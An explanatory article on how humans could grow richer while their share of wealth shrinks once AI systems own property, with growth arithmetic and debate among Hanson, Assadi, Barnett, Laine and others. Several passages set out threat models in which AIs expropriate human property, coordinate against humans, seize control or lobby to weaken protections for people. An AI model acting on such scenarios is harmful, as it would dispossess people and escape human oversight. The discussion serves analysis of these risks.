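# Absolute and relative human wealth in a fast-growing AI economy

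## How humans can grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks

Absolute human wealth is the total that humans own, and relative human wealth is that total as a share of everything owned by humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. As long as humans are the only owners, their share is always 100%, so the relative measure adds no information. Once AI systems also own property, the two measures can move in opposite directions, and writers on AI disagree about which one determines how safe, well off and politically influential humans will be.

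In the basic scenario, nobody does anything wrong, and courts enforce property law for AI systems as they do for humans. Some AI systems earn money, buy machines, data centres and company shares, and reinvest the income. Humans own such assets too and get richer every year, but the AI systems' assets grow faster, so after enough years humans own a small part of a very large total. Beren, who writes about AI, says in an essay on who will own capital after automation that almost all humans might live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Beren assumes lasting peace and expects the change to take decades or even centuries, depending on how far energy, computing power and construction time slow the AI economy.

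### Holdings, shares and owners

*Absolute holdings* are what humans own, measured by the goods and resources it can buy. If prices and everyone's dollar wealth both double, absolute holdings don't change. The *human share* is human-owned wealth divided by all wealth, human-owned and AI-owned. If human wealth grows from 99 units to 300 while AI wealth grows from 1 unit to 300, human holdings roughly triple, but the human share falls from 99% to 50%.

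A fall of this kind, in which nobody takes anything from humans, is called *dilution*, a term from company finance. When a company issues new shares to new investors, an existing shareholder keeps all her shares but owns a smaller fraction of the company. Her shares may still gain value if the new money makes the company more valuable. *Expropriation* is the taking of property without the owner's consent or fair payment, by force or by law. It would lower both humans' share of wealth and their absolute wealth, so either measure would reveal the loss.

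*AI-owned wealth* is property whose legal or effective owner is an AI system. Most of what people now call AI wealth is not AI-owned. A company's data centres, robots and trained models belong, through the company, to its shareholders, and count as human-owned however little human work goes into running them. Whatever humans hold through pension funds, foundations and governments is also human-owned. If humans owned every machine and AI system, the human share of wealth would stay at 100% however much work was automated and however fast the economy grew. The share can fall only if some AI system owns assets, meaning that it can keep the returns, reinvest them and sell the assets, and no human is entitled to take the money out.

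An AI can manage an asset without owning it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees, but the profits still belong to whoever put up the capital. The distinction between managing and owning is less clear when owners' rights are hard to use. Beren points out that investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know more about the business and care more about any one firm than a shareholder with a stake in hundreds. AI managers that work faster and understand more than the owners would reduce that control further. A shareholder who cannot find out what her company does, cannot replace its manager and never receives a dividend owns it in name only. The definition therefore includes effective owners, and a count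 of legal titles could understate AI-owned wealth.

### What the law allows

As of late 2026, no country seems to let an AI system hold property in its own name, so AI-owned wealth, measured by legal title, appears to be zero. At least four US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, and would attribute an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis.

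Delaware, the leading US state for company registration, is considering a draft bill that comes closer to creating an AI owner. It would create an "artificial intelligence company", run by an AI agent rather than by people. Its proposers say in Fortune (2026) that the company could hold and sell property at the agent's direction, and that its single member, roughly equivalent to a shareholder, would have to keep it adequately capitalised. The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), requires that member to be an entity organised under state law and to be able to terminate the agent. The company would own the assets and the member would own the company, so the wealth would formally remain human. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027 (Fasken, *AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026). Argentina's government has sent its Senate a similar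 bill for "automated companies", under which the company, not the AI program, would have the rights, obligations and assets (iProfesional, *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*).

### Growth without human labour

In an economy that grows by 3% a year, the wealth of one large group of owners cannot grow 30 percentage points a year faster than another's for long. A gap that large requires a much faster-growing economy, and the main reason to expect one is that machines may come to build machines without human help. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel explain the mechanism in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth inequality tends to grow without end unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a large war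 intervenes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

Capital, as Trammell and Patel use the word, is everything productive besides labour: the barber's chair and scissors, the equipment in a factory. Today capital needs workers to use it. A worker with two hands gains less from a third hammer than from the first two, and in general each extra unit of capital per worker raises output by less than the one before. In a common textbook formula, output is K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital, L is labour and the exponent 0.3 is capital's share of income. Trammell and Patel put this share at between 20 and 40% historically in developed countries. Doubling K while L stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Each machine then earns about 38% less than before, while wages rise. Such an economy cannot keep growing just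 by adding machines. Returns fall until new investment only replaces what wears out, and after that growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

If machines could do every job, including designing, building and repairing other machines, doubling the number of machines would double output, making output a constant times K. In an invented example, 100 units of machinery produce 50 units of goods a year. If the owners reinvest 70% of those goods and 5 units of machinery wear out, the stock grows by 35 − 5 = 30 units, or 30%. It grows by 30% again the next year because the return on each machine has not dropped. Trammell and Patel argue that invention keeps growth going in the present economy, but that in an automated one, each advance could permanently raise the growth rate by letting capital reproduce itself faster.

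The same change shifts the share of income from workers to owners. Take 100 workers and 1,000 robots that are each as productive as one worker. The workers produce one eleventh of the total, about 9%, and can earn at most that share. With 10,000 robots their share is about 1%, and with 100,000 it is about 0.1%. Their pay does not fall in this example, because each worker produces as much as before, but the robot owners' income grows. Pay could also fall if robots became cheaper to run, because no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Economists call capital and labour *gross substitutes* when capital's share of total income rises as capital accumulates, and *gross complements* when it falls.

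This scenario concerns a future economy, and evidence from the present one points the other way. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, for the United States at least, capital does not easily replace labour. They add that the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries, whereas an economy of self-reproducing machines would have sped up with each new invention. If human work stays indispensable for even some important goods, demand for it could soar and labour's share of income could rise. Trammell and Patel judge that full automation is hard to rule out because it would be so valuable, but they do not say when it will arrive. The very fast growth in the scenario depends on that judgement being right, but one group's share of wealth shrinks whenever another group's wealth grows faster, with or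 without full automation.

### The arithmetic of a falling share

Four things change the wealth of any group over a year: the returns on what it owns, what it spends, what it earns by working, and what it receives from others or pays to them. Dividing each by the group's wealth gives its growth rate:

growth rate = rate of return − spending / wealth + (earnings + net transfers) / wealth

Returns include rises in the value of assets, and net transfers are gifts, benefits and inheritances received from outside the group, minus taxes and gifts paid out. A family with $1,000,000 that makes a 6% return, spends $80,000, earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 in taxes grows its wealth by 6 − 8 + 5 − 1 = 2% a year. The same accounting holds for a household, a nation or an AI system. When machines do nearly all the work, earnings become negligible relative to growing wealth, so growth depends on the return,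 the fraction spent and the transfers. If two groups both make a 40% return, but one spends 10% of its wealth each year and the other 5%, their wealth grows at 30% and 35%. Whether humans and AI systems would differ in this way is disputed.

The *growth gap* is the yearly growth rate of AI-owned wealth minus that of human-owned wealth. To see what it does to the human share, let human wealth start at H₀ and grow at the rate h, and let AI-owned wealth start at A₀ and grow at the rate a. With continuous compounding, after t years the two are

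H = H₀·e^(h × t)  and  A = A₀·e^(a × t).

The human share is H / (H + A). Dividing top and bottom by H turns this into 1 / (1 + A/H), and A/H is the starting ratio A₀/H₀ multiplied by e^((a − h) × t). Writing R for the starting ratio of AI-owned to human-owned wealth gives

human share = 1 / (1 + R·e^(gap × t)).

Suppose humans begin with 99% of all wealth, so R is 1/99, and human wealth grows at 30% a year while AI-owned wealth grows at 35%. The two are equal when R·e^(0.05 × t) reaches 1, at t = ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 years. Humans hold 1% after twice that time, about 184 years. The final formula depends only on the difference between a and h, so the human share would follow the same path if human wealth grew at 3% and AI-owned wealth at 8%.

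| Year | Human share | Human wealth (start = 1) with growth of 30% against 35% | Human wealth (start = 1) with growth of 3% against 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 97% | 403 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 89% | 3.3 million | 4.5 |
| 92 | 50% | 970 billion | 16 |
| 150 | 5% | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 90 |
| 184 | 1% | 9.4 × 10²³ | 250 |

The third column is not a forecast, because limits on energy and materials would slow both kinds of owner long before human wealth had multiplied by a trillion. It is easier to picture the right-hand column, where humans end up 250 times as rich as they began and own a hundredth of the world's wealth. A slowdown delays the fall in humans' share only if it narrows the gap between the two growth rates. If growth rates of 30% and 35% fall to 3% and 8%, the dates in the table don't change. But if they fall to 3% and 3.5%, the gap is a tenth as large, and humans keep at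 least half of all wealth for about 920 years.

If AI-owned wealth grows 30 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, the two become equal after about 15 years and the human share falls to 1% after about 31, both within one working life. If, for example, human wealth grows at 5% a year and AI-owned wealth at 35%, humans are a little more than twice as rich as at the start when the two are equal, and between four and five times as rich when their share reaches 1%.

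The human share also falls unevenly. Each year it drops by roughly the gap times the human share times the AI share. With a gap of 5 points and a human share of 99%, the drop is about 0.05 percentage points a year, too little to stand out in national statistics. When humans and AIs each hold half the wealth, it is 1.25 points a year. Someone who looked only at the first twenty years of the table would see human wealth rising and the human share barely changing, and could easily conclude that the share had stabilized.

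If AI systems begin with 0.1% of all wealth instead of 1%, equality arrives after 138 years instead of 92, so a tenfold smaller start delays it by only 46 years. At a gap of 30 points, the delay is under 8 years. The human share stays at 100% permanently only if AI systems start with exactly zero wealth. Beren doubts that zero can last where AI agents act independently, because human owners will fail to capture all the value such agents create, and the rest can become the agents' first capital.

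The formula assumes constant growth rates, which no real economy has. If the gap varies from year to year, the sum of the yearly gaps replaces gap × t. Starting from 99%, the human share falls to half when that sum reaches about 460 percentage points, which takes 92 years at 5 points a year or about 15 years at 30. Years in which human wealth grows faster than AI wealth reduce the sum and delay that date. A levy that moves wealth from AI owners to humans also delays it, because it raises the growth rate of human wealth and lowers that of AI wealth.

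### Who holds the human total

"Human wealth" is the total held by some eight billion people, and many of them may gain nothing however fast it grows. By Trammell and Patel's count, about 25% of Americans have zero wealth, or negative wealth because they have borrowed against their future wages. Even a growth rate of 30% does nothing for them. In the bookkeeping above, they have no return and depend on earnings and transfers. In a fully automated economy their earnings would shrink as well, so they would have to rely on transfers.

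People who do own assets own very different kinds. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house one of the assets least likely to gain from automation, since it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Company shares would gain, but 42% of Americans held none in 2022. Newer AI firms might gain most, but many are private companies that only large investors can buy into. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

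Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini of about 0.75. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the rich hold more of the assets that would gain. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

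The effect is similar between countries. Poor countries have caught up in recent decades by importing equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Once labour no longer limits production, they can't catch up this way, and incomes per person stay roughly proportional to each country's starting capital, though some countries rich in the natural resources an automated economy needs are exceptions.

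Dilution can therefore happen among humans even if AI systems own nothing. If the people who save most and earn the highest returns take the place of the AI systems in the formula, everyone else's share of human wealth shrinks along the same curve. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen without a steep worldwide tax on capital. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those among them who saved most. Humans would then own all wealth, but most people would own almost nothing. By contrast, in the example with growth of 3% and 8%, humans hold only 1% of all wealth after 184 years, but if that were divided equally among a population of today's size, each person would have 250 times the present average.

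## The view that absolute holdings are enough

In the slower example above, humans end up with 250 times their present wealth and 1% of the total. Some writers would count that as a good outcome. They argue that how well a person's life goes depends on what she can buy and keep, and that other owners' wealth matters to her only if it affects either.

### Humans as retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made an early case for this view in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote it just after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they should worry more about law. He argues that someone forced to leave her country would look for a new one that valued her skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. She would not choose by comparing national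 answers to a survey of values, or pick a nation of short, stupid and sickly people so that she could outrank them. A retiree would care less about how her skills were valued but would still want low prices and safety.

Hanson argues that once robots are vastly more capable than people, all humans are in that retiree's position. They have little to sell, but they own property and need neighbours who respect it. If the robots keep peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans could prosper for a long time, and their "retirement income" should buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe.

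In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes one version of this future, an economy of "ems", or computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems do human jobs more cheaply than humans can, and because they are quick to copy, the economy doubles in size every month or so. Humans can no longer earn a living by working. But they owned everything before the ems arrived, so as a group they live on the returns from land, shares and other investments. They own a small part of a very large economy, and grow richer as it grows. Still, Hanson thinks people who have no savings, insurance or anyone to support them when the ems arrive could starve.

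Hanson grants one exception to the rule that absolute wealth is what counts. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, he observes that many people want things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Richer bidders will get these, however well off everyone else is. The problem is worse when the rich bidders have the same tastes as everyone else. If they prefer mountains, sea views stay affordable, so on this point humans should hope for AI neighbours with values unlike their own. Hanson thinks modest savings would be enough for survival, given the high interest rates of the past and secure property rights in the future.

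*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted humans to flourish would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is surely right, but it does not show that trade and law would leave humans badly off. The argument also works only if someone can build such an AI and its successors keep its values.

### Why AI owners might leave humans alone

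Retirees need a reason to expect that younger and stronger people will keep respecting their savings. Guive Assadi offers one in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026. He defended it that February in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a professional interest in AI development going ahead.

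He proposes that AIs with stable goals, which he thinks current systems lack, should have the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own anything a person can own. He then considers the hardest case for humans, in which AIs do all the work and humans are pure *rentiers*, people who live entirely on returns from property.

He starts with the benefits of secure property for its owners. It settles who may use what, so people don't have to search for an empty house each evening. It also gives people a reason to work and invest. A restaurant owner who expects to lose the restaurant tomorrow may not bother to clean the floors. These benefits depend on shared expectations. Each owner respects the others' property because she expects them to respect hers, much as each driver keeps to one side of the road because the others do. Economists call a rule that everyone settles on in this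 way a *focal point*. Such a rule can hold among strangers who dislike each other and have nothing to trade.

Assadi then argues that seizing one group's property weakens everyone's expectation of keeping their own. His example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, and there would be less to buy. Dividing Alaska's property among the other 340 million or so Americans would give each a one-time gain of about $3,000, and a lasting fall in confidence could easily cost them more. His main evidence that mass confiscation ruins economies is Russia after the Bolsheviks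 took over land and industry.

But Alaskans work and pay taxes, while the humans in Assadi's scenario produce nothing. AIs that own property might reason that they could expropriate only the owners who are no longer useful. Assadi answers that AIs will expect to become useless themselves. In the AXRP interview he imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to best, all of which work and save. As progress continues, the A systems will one day have nothing to contribute and, like the humans, will have savings but no job. A rule that idle owners forfeit their property would threaten them, so they have reason to oppose it from the start. The B systems have the same reason, because they can expect to become useless a little later.

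Even if the C systems knew that nothing would ever replace them, they would still depend on the labour of the A and B systems. If seizing human property frightened those systems into refusing work or demanding higher pay for the risk, the C systems would bear the cost. Whether they gained overall would depend on how much humans owned. If humans hold 1% of all wealth, seizing all of it makes AI owners about 1% richer, and a loss of confidence that takes slightly more than 1% off the value of everything else cancels the gain. If humans hold half, the same seizure doubles AI wealth. A falling share could therefore make humans safer, because there would be less to gain by robbing them, but only if the alarm among other owners did not shrink along with the amount taken.

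The argument would also fail if AIs settled on a different rule that protects their own property but not humans' property. Assadi considers three such rules.

A single superintelligent system might hold all property rights. An AI that overtook civilisation in days would have no other owners to alarm, and Assadi concedes that his proposal offers little protection against it. He thinks such a system is unlikely. The usual route to it is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, and he gives that loop a 5 to 10% chance, partly because the stock of chips could not grow much in so short a time.

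Rights might instead belong only to systems that coordinate far better than humans can. If AIs could act as one, they would not need property rules to prevent conflict among themselves, and could rob humans without fear. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have reasons to hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AIs may reduce these problems, but neural networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them, so an AI could not prove its intentions just by handing over its code. A large difference in skill also does not usually lead to robbery within one legal system. Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though it uses contracts and software he may never understand.

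In the last alternative, AIs can own property and humans cannot, simply because they are human. Assadi asks why the world should divide between humans and AIs when it could divide into many coalitions that each contain both. One answer is that the law might create this division. If AIs have no rights and humans own them, every AI has the same grievance against humans, as slaves had against their owners before slave revolts. Giving AIs property removes that grievance and gives them something to lose. Hanson similarly advises in Overcoming Bias that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both.

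In the interview, Assadi says that AIs will control most property "kind of regardless of what we do", unless nobody builds them, because they will be more capable than humans, earn higher wages and invest the money. He treats this as the ordinary result of a working market and not a reason for humans to fight. But his proposal to free company-owned AIs would cause a sudden initial drop in the human share of wealth, and would also reduce the absolute holdings of the AIs' human owners. Assadi compares freeing them to the abolition of slavery. He suggests that companies could train AIs that willingly hand over their wages, or that the law could leave a company a partial stake in each AI it builds.

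He puts the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% even with these rights in place, and guesses it would be twice as high without them.

### If humans still have work to sell

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, also want AIs to own property, but they rely on trade to keep humans safe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In the paper's model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If both keep the peace, they have 6,000 between them. Both sides attack if they have no way to make binding promises.

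A treaty not to attack would not help, because a breach would leave nobody able to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose small contracts instead. AIs might supply a cancer cure in return for computing time. In their game, each completed exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and play continues until someone attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, a peaceful side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack. The numbers are only illustrative, and more exchanges would be needed if the players valued later gains less than earlier ones. The peace also holds only if neither side knows in advance which exchange will be the last. AIs also need property rights, because contracts are worthless to them if they cannot keep what they earn.

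All this requires humans to have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in resources would protect humans only for a time. Once each resource has gone to whoever values it most, that trade stops, and humans are safe in the long run only if their labour stays valuable. They think it might, even if AIs become better at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because half an hour away from her clients would cost her $500. An AI with more valuable work to do might hire humans to maintain its servers for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI, unlike Alice, can copy itself and do both jobs at once, so its time may not be scarce.

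Neither proposal makes human safety depend on the human share of wealth. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans are safe while they are useful, whereas Assadi argues that they are safe because they are owners in a system that other owners need. Salib and Goldstein's argument fails in the fully automated economy of the earlier growth examples, where human labour earns next to nothing, so a defender of absolute holdings has to rely on Assadi's argument there.

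### Peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, objects to treating every decline in human power as one kind of disaster. In what he calls *peaceful disempowerment*, humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and influence over decisions but keep their lives, property and legal rights. Violent disempowerment involves slaughter or another catastrophe. Barnett would not call disempowerment peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth, subverted the courts and legislatures until humans had no rights left, or heated the atmosphere until people could not survive.

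Barnett borrows a comparison from Beren. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held almost all the capital in most societies. Over the next one or two centuries, that class came to play only a minor role. Many individual landowners still did well, because industry created new wealth instead of taking theirs, and they could invest in industry. But they lost control of politics, so the comparison supports Barnett's view on welfare but gives little reassurance that humans would keep their political standing.

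Barnett also makes the moral claim that a peaceful loss of humanity's dominance need not make the future worse. He compares it to adults letting children grow up, acquire full legal freedom and perhaps become powerful. If an AI's mind is about as sophisticated as a human's, he doesn't think running on silicon is a reason to deny it the same freedom. He leans towards *preference utilitarianism*, the view that what matters morally is how far beings with preferences get what they want. On that view, a world in which AIs own most things and use them to satisfy their own rich and complex preferences could be very good. He still favours extending freedoms to AIs gradually, because nobody has much experience of how AIs would use them.

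This claim depends on predictions about AI minds that others dispute. Barnett expects advanced AIs to have preferences as varied and interesting as human ones, and probably to be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests to him that it serves a useful function and could arise in machines that behave in similar ways. If he is wrong, and AIs feel nothing or spend their wealth on something pointless, the resources they own benefit no one.

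Someone can accept Barnett's claims about human welfare and reject his claims about morality. A person who thinks that AIs have no experiences could agree that people would live very well on 1% of all wealth, and still think it a terrible waste for machines to hold the other 99% when it might have supported trillions of happy lives. Another person might welcome AIs as moral equals and yet expect them to rob humans at the first opportunity. Evidence about prices, courts and crime bears on whether humans whose share of wealth has shrunk would be safe and well off, but it cannot show whether AIs deserve a say in the future. Hanson's and Assadi's case for absolute holdings does not depend on whether AIs deserve one, because it concerns only what happens to humans.

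### Having enough and having as much

Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) is the best-known defence in moral philosophy of caring about how much people have rather than the gaps between them. Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. He called this the *doctrine of sufficiency*. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to stay alive, but only forty units exist. If the units were divided equally, each person would get four and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

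Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are usually disturbed by how bad poor people's lives are, and those lives would be just as bad if nobody were rich. He also thought that comparing wealth does harm, because it distracts people from asking what they need for the lives they want. By "enough" he meant more than subsistence. A person has enough money when she is content, or could reasonably be content, to have no more than she does. He rejected equality only as an ideal in its own right. His argument allows that a gap in wealth might still matter for its effects, such as the political influence it gives the rich.

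Paula Casal replied in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) that the doctrine combines two theses. She does not dispute the positive thesis, that it matters whether people have enough. She rejects the negative thesis, that further principles such as equality have no force once people have enough. A society where everyone has enough still has windfalls and burdens to distribute. It seems wrong to say that dividing a windfall fairly is no more just than giving all of it to the person who is already richest.

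Her objection is especially strong in a fast-growing AI economy. If "enough" means five times what an average person owns today, and total wealth grows ten-thousandfold, then giving everyone enough would take only a tiny part of that wealth. Frankfurt's doctrine would govern only that part and leave the rest to whoever claimed it first.

The best reply gives up the strict negative thesis. The political philosopher Liam Shields has suggested that reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but do not have to disappear. Someone who accepts this can admit that a fairer division of the surplus would be better, but hold that it matters far less than keeping everyone above the threshold. This concedes that a fall in the human share would be a moral loss, though a small one. But it fits most people's judgement that a billionaire has a weaker complaint against a richer billionaire than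 a hungry person has against either.

Strict equality would not do much for the human share either. Egalitarians want equality between persons, and if AIs are persons too, there may be very many of them. With a thousand AI persons for every human, an equal division would leave humanity with about 0.1% of all wealth. An egalitarian can demand a large share for humans only if AI owners do not count morally, count for less, or are few. Casal's objection is therefore strongest against a future in which a small number of humans or AIs own nearly everything.

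### What has to hold

The case for absolute holdings depends on conditions that may fail, the first of which is stable property rights. Assadi's argument is about total expropriation. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose what they have. He also assumes that there will be many AIs at different levels of ability, and that most of them will expect to need the law's protection one day. His argument applies less well to partial takings. Owners everywhere pay taxes, so a levy that took 3% of humans' wealth each year might alarm no one else, although it would wipe out all the growth in the 3% example.

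Necessities must also stay affordable. Hanson's modest savings are enough only if the return on them outpaces the prices of food, housing and energy. A person who spends C a year, earns a return of r and faces prices that rise at the rate g can live on her savings indefinitely if they come to at least

C / (r − g).

To spend $20,000 a year at a 30% return, she needs about $67,000 if prices are steady and $400,000 if they rise by 25% a year. If prices rise by 30% or more a year, no amount is enough. People who start with no wealth would still need transfers, which secure property does not provide.

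Finally, absolute holdings are enough only if AIs that own property do not turn the rules against humans. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2009 that a democracy admitting very many immigrants might worry that they would vote to overturn the laws under which natives prosper. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs contract, property and tort rights, and think political rights for them are probably unnecessary. But AIs could influence the law without voting, as companies do by lobbying. If AIs held most of the world's money, they could press for looser limits on heat or pollution, which could harm people but not machines. Such a change could leave humans worse off even if they kept all their property.

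## The view that the share is what counts

Most writers who worry about the human share accept that people who own 1% of a vast economy may live very well. They worry about how the other 99% of it will be used, and whether governments and companies will have a reason to keep serving people who contribute almost nothing.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several ways of losing power. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and *domination* means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people. Bales writes about AIs that seize power, but his terms also fit a peaceful loss of power. Absolute wealth protects people mainly from incapacitation. Someone 250 times as rich as today's average person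 could still have no say in civilisation's future, and could live at the mercy of those who do.

Arguments that the human share of wealth matters often conflate three claims. The first, about control, is that whoever owns most of the wealth decides how most of it is used. The second, about incentives, is that states and firms look after people because they need them. The third is about "real power", Trammell and Patel's term for whatever lets a group insist on a say in the rules.

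### Control over what the economy does

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so most of what the economy produces is something a person wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which humans stay rich but this is no longer true, which it calls *relative disempowerment*. Growth looks healthy in the national statistics, but nearly all of it goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that no human understands or wants. The paper would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's life got worse, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends it had chosen.

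For some purposes, such as building hospitals, only the amount of money matters. Humans who are 250 times richer can build more hospitals than they can now, even with 1% of all wealth. But the effect of a boycott depends on the boycotters' share of sales. If humans provide 70% of a company's sales and a tenth of them stop buying, the company loses 7% of its revenue. If humans provide 1%, the same boycott costs it 0.1%. Shareholders' voting power also depends on the share of the company they own. Humans with large holdings but a small share of all wealth could pay for nearly anything they wanted, though they could rarely stop or redirect what other owners were doing.

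*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives a reason to expect control to follow capital more closely than it does today. The argument is in the chapter *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, first published on Rudolf Laine's blog. Money is currently a clumsy way to buy talent, because investors often can't recognise it, there isn't much of it, and the most gifted people tend to care more about their own projects than about pay. AI that can do any job would remove these obstacles. Anyone who can afford the chips could run copies of the best AI researcher and have them work on whatever the owner likes. People who start with ideas and no money would then lose their advantage. A venture fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for human founders. Science and intellectual life would offer outsiders no better route. Politics might stay open to them longest, because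 most voters probably want a human in the job and politicians write the rules.

Laine therefore forecasts a static society, in which whoever has capital when AI replaces labour keeps the lead. A family might be important because an uncle was on the technical staff at OpenAI, much as a feudal family was important because an ancestor fought in a famous battle. Laine doesn't expect governments to reduce the inequality. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that every large reduction in the past came from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. In his best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone has a great standard of living but hardly anyone can change anything beyond their own social circle.

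A society can be static without the human share falling, since every share stays where it is when the growth gap is zero. But Laine's argument shows why a fall would be hard to reverse. A group that had fallen behind could no longer catch up by working.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives several reasons to doubt the freeze. He thinks the most likely is that democratic governments will keep control of the AIs. Voters tolerate large fortunes today because capitalism drives growth, but they might feel less generous towards immortal billionaires who do nothing. A tax that made large fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually level them. Alexander also points out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy. If people settle the galaxy, most of them may never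 meet anyone much richer than they are. This second argument applies only to inequality among humans. The tax would also work on AIs that own wealth, but only while humans still control the governments that levy it.

A defender of absolute holdings can say, more basically, that nobody has this kind of control now, and that humanity has never collectively chosen what the economy is for. An average person owns about one eight-billionth of the world's wealth and decides nothing about the rest. If the human share fell to 1%, her fraction would be one 800-billionth, and she would hardly notice the loss of influence.

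This is a good answer to anyone who imagines humanity steering the economy on purpose, but people can also shape an economy without coordinating. Nearly everyone wants food they can digest, air they can breathe and medicine that works on human bodies, so billions of separate purchases add up to an economy that suits humans. AIs that own wealth would not want these things for themselves, though they might want them on humans' behalf. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat the handover of decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AIs with the right aims might run things better. How much humans should give up to keep control then depends on how far they can trust the AIs' aims.

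Of the three claims, this one depends most directly on the share. More precisely, it depends on the human share of all spending and investment, which wages could keep high as long as people had well-paid work. Once wages are negligible, the human share of wealth determines that share.

### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, regulating and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and minds to run, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that can run without people.

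The argument begins with the economy. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. People have money to buy things like coffee mainly because somebody wants their work. Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI will undercut firms that don't, and a firm that insists on close human supervision may be too slow to compete. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers must cover minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers but currently face few such costs for AI systems. People who expect this will also spend less on training for jobs that machines may soon do, which will make human workers even less competitive.

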